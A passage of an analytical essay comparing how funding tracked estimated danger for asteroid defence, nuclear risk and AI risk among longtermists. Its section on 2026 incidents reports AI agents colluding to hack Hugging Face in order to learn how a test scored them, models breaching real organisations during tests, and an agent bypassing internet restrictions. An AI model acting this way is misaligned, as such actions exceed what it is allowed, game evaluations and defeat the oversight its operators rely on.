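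The survey lowered the estimated risk without changing the asteroids' orbits, so the change was what Ord calls evidential. If astronomers had found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth, the estimate would have risen enormously. The lower estimate should last, since astronomers can predict the orbits of the known objects far ahead.

Later evidence was also reassuring. Discover's *New Survey Softens Fears of Asteroid Impacts* reported that NASA's infrared satellite WISE had helped astronomers pass the 90% target, and that its data suggested there were about 19,500 mid-sized asteroids near the Earth instead of 35,000. GiveWell, which advises donors, noted in an overview of the problem that NASA had found every near-Earth asteroid as large as the one believed to have killed the dinosaurs.

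As astronomers found more asteroids, comets made up a larger share of the remaining danger, though they were no more dangerous than before. Comets that take more than 200 years to orbit the Sun accounted for less than 1% of the original risk. The Council expected that they might account for most of the unknown risk once astronomers had also found the smaller asteroids. These comets would give between a few months and a few years of warning, so extending the asteroid search would not be enough to deal with them.

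### NASA's budget over the same years

The success of the Spaceguard Survey freed up hardly any money because the survey was cheap. NASA spent $3.3 million on the search in 2008. In 2005, Congress had told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but did not provide the money to do it.

The table shows NASA's spending on planetary defence in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. The figures up to 2019 come from Dreier's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (2019), and the later ones from NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025).

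| Financial year | Total | Spacecraft projects | Surveys and other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3.3 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 0 | 20.4 |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 0 | 40.5 |
| 2018 | 76 | 41 | 35 |
| 2019 | 157 | 98 | 59 |
| 2024 | 296.7 | 255.7 | 41.0 |
| 2026 (requested) | 304.2 | 266.3 | 38.0 |
| 2027 (projected) | 346.3 | 305.5 | 40.8 |
| 2028 (projected) | 81.0 | 37.1 | 44.0 |

NASA's asteroid defense budget grew ninetyfold between 2008 and 2024, although astronomers had by then removed more than nine-tenths of the estimated risk. Nearly all the growth after 2014 went to spacecraft, and NASA spent about as much on surveys and other work in 2024 as in 2014.

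Dreier points out that the arguments for searching were the same in 2010 as in 2005, and he looks to politics to explain the growth in funding. The first two large increases came when NASA wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid. In its 2011 budget request, the agency proposed raising spending on the search from $3.8 million to about $20 million, and said the search would find destinations for human exploration. It proposed doubling the amount for 2014, when it was planning to drag a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to visit.

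Congress then began funding the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) before NASA had formally proposed it. DART was a spacecraft designed to crash into an asteroid and change its orbit. Dreier thinks members of Congress were interested mainly because a laboratory in Maryland would manage the project and had no other planetary missions coming up. The test succeeded in September 2022.

Frightening events seem to have had little effect on funding for work on asteroids. In February 2013 a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people, but Dreier says the White House had already settled its budget request for 2014. Close approaches by asteroids in 1989 and 2004 led Congress to give NASA new instructions but little new money.

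Dreier's evidence is mostly the timing and wording of budget requests. It shows how NASA justified the increases, but NASA might have won some of the money anyway. The National Research Council's report also came out in early 2010, and Dreier credits it with laying the scientific groundwork.

### Was it right to spend more as the risk fell?

Spending more on a shrinking danger can make sense if the extra money still does a lot of good. The large asteroids had been cheap to find because they are bright, but finding the smaller ones required better instruments, which nobody had yet paid for.

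NASA's main new instrument is NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that can detect dark asteroids and those that approach from the direction of the Sun. It will cost about $1.6 billion. If it helped prevent an average of 20 deaths a year for 50 years, that would be 1,000 deaths prevented at $1.6 million each, before the cost of deflecting anything. The 20 is an invented figure, less than half of the 45 or so deaths a year that the Council attributed to smaller objects. American government agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so the telescope looks worthwhile even if a planner ignores future generations. It will most likely find nothing on a collision course and save nobody, so its value depends on the small chance that it does find something.

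Progress with the older telescopes was also slow. Astronomers had found 24% of the objects at least 140 metres wide by September 2014 and 45% by April 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). At that rate, they would need more than 20 more years to reach the 90% target. NASA plans to launch NEO Surveyor by June 2028 and to reach the target within 10 to 12 years of operation.

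Moving on to smaller asteroids was therefore reasonable given what people knew, but the delay is harder to defend. Congress set the target in 2005, yet NASA asked for little money until 2010 and didn't commit to building the telescope until 2022. By then, the government had spread out the payments because budgets were tight, which pushed the planned launch back from 2026 to 2028 and raised the expected cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion.

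The growing budget did not bring many more staff. In 2014 the NASA Office of Inspector General found one executive running the programme. In May 2025 the headquarters office still had only one full-time civil servant, and the equivalent of about three full-time staff once part-timers were counted. Some ground-based observatories had put off repairs, and one needed to replace two old cameras. NEO Surveyor will produce many more discoveries for observatories like these to follow up, so a planner who looked only at the total budget would miss a likely bottleneck.

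NASA's spending on planetary defence was projected to fall from $346.3 million in 2027 to $81.0 million in 2028, mainly because construction of the telescope would end. NASA expected its spending on other planetary defence work to rise slightly. The Inspector General was concerned that there was no money for another mission after the telescope, such as a spacecraft that could quickly inspect a threatening asteroid.

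Planetary defence has otherwise done well in recent budgets. Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder* reported that the Trump administration proposed cutting NASA's science programmes by 47% in 2026, but the administration asked for slightly more for planetary defence than NASA had spent in 2024. Congress rejected most of the science cuts and gave NEO Surveyor $300 million instead of the $266.3 million requested, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. A House committee's bill for 2027 also rejects some of the administration's proposed NASA cuts (Villafranca 2026, *FY2027 Appropriations Update*).

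### Asteroid 2024 YR4

In late December 2024 astronomers discovered an asteroid, 2024 YR4, and calculated a small chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. Such chances are common for new discoveries and usually fall to zero within a few days, according to The Space Review. This one instead rose past 1% in January 2025, the threshold at which NASA must notify the rest of the American government about any object more than 10 metres wide. It peaked at 3.1%, according to The Asteroid News' *JWST Observations Rule Out Lunar Impact by 2024 YR4*. In February, further observations reduced it to almost zero.

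Better observations can make an asteroid impact look more likely before they rule it out. As a simplified example, suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross somewhere along a line 1.27 million km long, and every point on the line is equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 km wide and sits on the line, so the chance of a hit is 1%. If new observations shorten the line to 410,000 km and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%. If later observations shorten the line until it no longer includes the Earth, the chance falls to zero.

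The rise was real evidence of danger, and it was reasonable to become more worried in January, but the rise was not very surprising. If the calculations are sound, then of the asteroids whose estimated chance of impact reaches 1%, up to about a third will go on to reach 3.1% and only one in a hundred will hit.

When asteroid 2024 YR4 faded from view, it still had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon, according to Universe Today. Debris from an impact could have damaged satellites around the Earth. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* explains that most astronomers did not expect to see the asteroid again until 2028, but one team realised that the James Webb Space Telescope might spot it during two short periods in February 2026. The observations made the prediction more than 30 times as precise, according to *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*.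 The asteroid will miss the Moon by about 22,900 km. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) reports that the team also ruled out any collision with the Earth in the next 100 years.

Watching the asteroid instead of building a spacecraft to deflect it was the right decision. Telescope time cost little, the answer was likely to come quickly, and there was at least a 96.9% chance that a deflection mission would have been unnecessary. But the decision depended on getting an answer soon. If the chance of impact had stayed at 3% until 2028, only four years would have remained before the possible impact. Planetary defence experts thought even eight years was too short to prepare a deflection mission, according to Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all*.

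NASA's trigger therefore worked for sending a message, but nobody had a spacecraft ready to launch in response. The National Research Council had warned about this problem in 2010. Deflecting an asteroid takes years or decades, so governments may have to begin while an impact is still unlikely. They may wait too long unless they have decided in advance at what probability of impact they will begin.

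2024 YR4 is about 60 metres wide, smaller than the 140-metre minimum in the survey target, but it could have destroyed a city. The Council reported a simulation of objects over 50 metres wide that would hit the Earth within 50 years. Even with improved surveys, more than 10% hit before anyone found them, and astronomers usually recognised the others as dangerous only weeks or months ahead. For asteroids of this size, plans to evacuate people may therefore save more lives than plans to deflect the asteroid.

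### The peace dividend

Nuclear danger fell instead because the Soviet Union and the United States became less hostile and, from 1986, began to reduce the world's stockpile of warheads. People could reverse both of these changes.

American military spending fell from about 6% of national income in the mid-1980s to about 3% in 2000. By then, the difference was worth roughly $300 billion a year. Politicians called such savings the "peace dividend".

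The savings are hard to trace because a government that spends less on tanks does not earmark the money it saves. The federal budget moved from a large deficit in the early 1990s to a surplus in 1998, so part of the savings probably went into reducing government borrowing. Economic growth also raised tax revenue in those years, and nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement came from military cuts.

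The United States spent very little on reducing the nuclear danger that remained. Through the Nunn–Lugar programme, which Congress set up in 1991, it paid to dismantle missiles and secure nuclear material in the former Soviet Union. The programme received about $400 million a year in the 1990s, well under 1% of what the country was saving by 2000.

Cutting the military budget was a reasonable response to the end of the Cold War, because much of the money had paid for conventional forces whose main enemy no longer existed. But the 1990s were also an unusually good time to reduce nuclear danger, because Russia was willing to let Americans help destroy its weapons. That opportunity was unlikely to last. The United States could probably have spent several times as much on this work, if there were enough good projects, and still kept almost all of the savings from the military cuts.

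### The loss of nuclear expertise

By the time Ord finished *The Precipice*, nuclear war seemed to him like a "forgotten menace". He wrote in the book that war between great powers was almost unthinkable in the coming decade, though he warned that a century was a long time. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia and the United States used more threatening language about nuclear retaliation and raised the readiness of their forces. By early 2024, Ord thought the tension had fallen from its peak and never reached the level of the Cuban Missile Crisis, but that the situation was still much worse than anyone had expected when he wrote the book.

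The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear risk, announced in 2021 that it would end its support. Ord reports that total funding roughly halved, which suggests that other donors did not fill the gap. Some nuclear experts had to find other careers when, in his view, the world needed them more than it had for three decades.

The foundation made its decision before the invasion, so criticising it for failing to foresee the war would be unfair. But it knew how much of the field depended on its funding. If returns were logarithmic and nothing else changed, cutting the field's funding to 55% of its previous level would make the next dollar about 1.8 times as valuable. If the danger also doubled, the next dollar would be about 3.6 times as valuable. A donor in this position could reasonably leave, but it should either find others to take over first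 or reduce its grants slowly enough for other donors to respond.

Arms control experts may also have had more influence than their small budgets suggest. Ord says their work helped persuade the American government to create New START, the arms control treaty that was due to expire in February 2026. He thought they might now make the difference between a steep and a slight rise in the number of warheads. Influence is hard to measure, but if Ord is even partly right, the field lost its funding at a very bad time.

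Ord describes something similar in public health. One explanation he had heard for the weakness of health institutions during Covid was that they had lost the necessary skills over decades of not needing them. An organisation can become much less able to respond in this way even if it keeps its name and budget.

Keeping unused expertise is not always worth the cost. Suppose the example foundation could keep a small team of nuclear specialists for 2 units a year. If it dismissed them and the danger returned, rebuilding the team would cost 10 units and take five years. If the danger has a 5% chance of returning each year, the expected cost of rebuilding is half a unit a year, a quarter of the cost of keeping the team.

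The foundation also has to count the harm that specialists could have prevented during those five years. If that harm is worth more than 30 units, the expected loss from dismissing the team is more than 5% of 40, or 2 units a year, and the foundation should keep the team. So the main reason to keep experts through quiet periods is usually the time it takes to replace them, and the money saved on hiring matters little. These figures are invented, but the reasoning suggests keeping enough specialists to train others rather than a whole field at full strength.

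### Why some longtermists turned away from extinction

The change in AI was partly in which danger people thought was most important. In May 2026, Hutchinson wrote in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* that many longtermists had once concentrated on events that would kill everyone, but now seemed more interested in dangers such as extreme concentration of power, in which a few people use AI to take control.

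She found three developments in the world that could justify the change. First, making AI safe looked more promising than ten years earlier. People had feared that AI might not understand human goals at all, but modern systems can often work out what someone wants from a short, vague request. When they misbehave, for example by cheating to complete a task, their aims are usually easy to understand. More people were also working on the problem, so one more researcher might make less difference.

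The speed of AI progress also mattered. Nobody would have time to seize control of AI if it went from nearly useless to far beyond human ability within days, while governments could adapt if it improved very slowly. Hutchinson thought medium-speed progress could be the most favourable for would-be rulers, because they could make plans before governments had time to stop them. Her third reason was that the American government seemed unusually opposed to AI safety laws and less respectful of the separation of powers.

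Her first reason is weaker than it may seem, because an AI system can understand what people want without caring about it. Ord had made this distinction in 2024, when he said the challenge was no longer to give AI systems enough information about ethics but to make them care. Evidence that AI understands people rules out one way of losing control of it, but not others.

Hutchinson also suspected that longtermists had changed their minds for reasons that had little to do with evidence. The turmoil on OpenAI's board had made the ambitions of AI companies more vivid. American politics had become more divided, making democracy feel more fragile. As more people became interested in AI, longtermists had a reason to emphasise dangers the public found believable. She worried that she was partly following the mood of the people around her.

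She remained unsure that other dangers were as important as extinction, because extinction is permanent and the effects of most other events fade. AI might help to keep a dictator in power, but rapid technological change has often upset the balance of power. In the end she gave dangers other than extinction somewhat more priority than before, without much confidence.

### MacAskill's reply and his survey

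In a comment on the essay, MacAskill argued that AI safety had always been mainly about who would guide the future, rather than about extinction in the sense that matters for the long term. He thought that if AI took control from humanity, the human species would probably survive, and that AI would settle other star systems whether or not it did. He saw a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 would stop life from Earth ever spreading to the stars. He thought it more than 50% likely that some event by then would meaningfully change the long-term value of civilisation, and somewhat less likely that there would be such an event with effects people could predict.

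MacAskill defended the claim about survival by pointing out how little people need. Supporting the whole of present civilisation takes about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources. If even a few AI systems cared slightly about keeping some people alive, they could do so with a tiny share of those resources. One commenter replied that there were strong arguments that extinction is the most likely result of losing control. MacAskill's argument shows that keeping people alive would take few resources, but that is not enough if none of the AI systems that hold power has any reason to do it.

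The disagreement is partly about labels, because MacAskill's model counts a takeover by AI systems with worthless goals as an existential catastrophe even if people survive.

MacAskill offered some evidence that priorities had changed. In February 2026 he asked people at the Existential Security Summit to rank nine areas by where they would assign a very capable person. AI-enabled concentration of power came first, and misaligned AI that seeks power came second. AI's effect on people's ability to reason and coordinate tied for third with governance after artificial general intelligence arrives. Biological risk came fifth.

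Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they had probably selected themselves. Even in a random sample of 16, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about ±25 percentage points. A single survey also cannot show that opinions have changed. MacAskill asked where one more person should go, so someone could have ranked concentration of power first while believing that AI takeover was far more dangerous but already had plenty of researchers.

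He thought this was close to the truth. By his estimate, people in effective altruism and AI safety still devoted 10 to 100 times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, to AI safety as to AI-enabled concentration of power. If he was right, longtermists had changed their opinions more than their spending. He thought the shift corrected a division that had become too lopsided.

### Did people change their minds?

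The group's membership may also have changed more than its members' views. One commenter suggested that many people who cared most about extinction had stopped calling themselves longtermists because the label had become a liability. Suppose 60 of 100 longtermists concentrate on extinction and 40 on other dangers. If half of the 60 drop the label, the share concentrating on extinction falls from 60% to 43% (30 of 70), although nobody has changed their mind.

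The starting point is uncertain too. Another commenter thought the community had been unusually focused on extinction two or three years earlier, and that a decade ago people had talked more about hopeful visions of the future, though Hutchinson did not remember it that way. If the commenter was right, part of the change was a return to an older pattern.

Organisations' work since 2022 suggests that their priorities have broadened but still include preventing extinction. Forethought has published research on improving the future and on concentration of power. A commenter announced a fellowship on defence against biological threats at the research organisation Pivotal, and described it as more focused on avoiding extinction than most AI safety projects. The collapse of the FTX Foundation in 2022 also changed what the community could afford, whatever its members believed about the risks.

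One danger can also increase another. One commenter pointed out that a dictator might give AI systems a lot of control to stay in power, which would make it easier for the systems to take over. Preventing concentration of power would then also reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, two months after Hutchinson published her essay, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The attack provided evidence directly relevant to her first reason. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

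At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

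These incidents gave people a reason to worry more about losing control of AI, but they also fit part of Hutchinson's description. METR concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scoring them, which is an understandable aim and very different from a plan to destroy humanity. It is still troubling that hundreds of agents worked together to break into another company for this purpose.

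How far someone should revise their view depends on what they had expected. Suppose a longtermist thought there was a 20% chance that keeping control of AI would be very hard, and that incidents like these were twice as likely if so. By Bayes' rule, their estimate should rise to about 33%. Someone who had expected such incidents whether or not control was very hard should barely change their estimate. The incidents are also not independent, since several happened in similar tests and may have had similar causes.

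On these invented figures, preventing AI takeover would become about 1.7 times as valuable. MacAskill thought it already received at least ten times the resources of work on concentration of power. If returns were logarithmic and the two problems were otherwise equal, the next unit of work on concentration of power would have been at least ten times as valuable as the next unit on AI takeover, and a 1.7-fold increase would not reverse the order. But if the next unit of work on AI takeover had already been nearly as valuable, because the problem was more tractable or the danger was greater, the same increase could make it the higher priority again.

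OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. After the September incident, it said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. In his essay that month, Amodei called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress, and Altman agreed this was necessary, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

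It is less clear whether longtermists returned to their earlier priorities. MacAskill conducted his survey five months before the Hugging Face attack, so it does not cover their response. The calls for a slowdown do not settle the question either, because Hutchinson had already noted that pausing AI development would give the world more time to prepare for every kind of danger from AI, so people who fear dictators and people who fear extinction can both support it.

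### How the cases compare

Resources did not simply follow the estimated danger in any of the three cases. NASA's budget grew after the estimated risk from asteroids fell. Donors cut funding for nuclear work shortly before the danger rose. Longtermists interested in AI appear to have changed their rankings while most of their resources stayed where they were.

Some of these mismatches were reasonable. NASA had a good reason to look for smaller asteroids, even if it received the money partly for other reasons. The loss of funding for nuclear work seems harder to justify, because the field depended heavily on one donor and would be slow to replace its experts. In AI, moving some people to a neglected problem could make sense even if the older problem remained more dangerous.

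The quality of the evidence also differed. Astronomers could remeasure the position of 2024 YR4 and settle whether it would hit Earth within about two months. Nobody can measure the probability of nuclear war this way, and experts can watch the same AI incident and disagree about what it means. This difference may help explain why the asteroid case went comparatively well. But NASA also had instructions from Congress and wide public support, while a private foundation can leave a field whenever its board chooses. Three cases are too few to separate these explanations, and all three come mostly from the United States.

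The outcomes so far also do not show who was right. No large asteroid struck while NASA's search was short of money, and no nuclear war broke out after the MacArthur Foundation left the nuclear field, but both outcomes were very likely whether or not the decisions were good.
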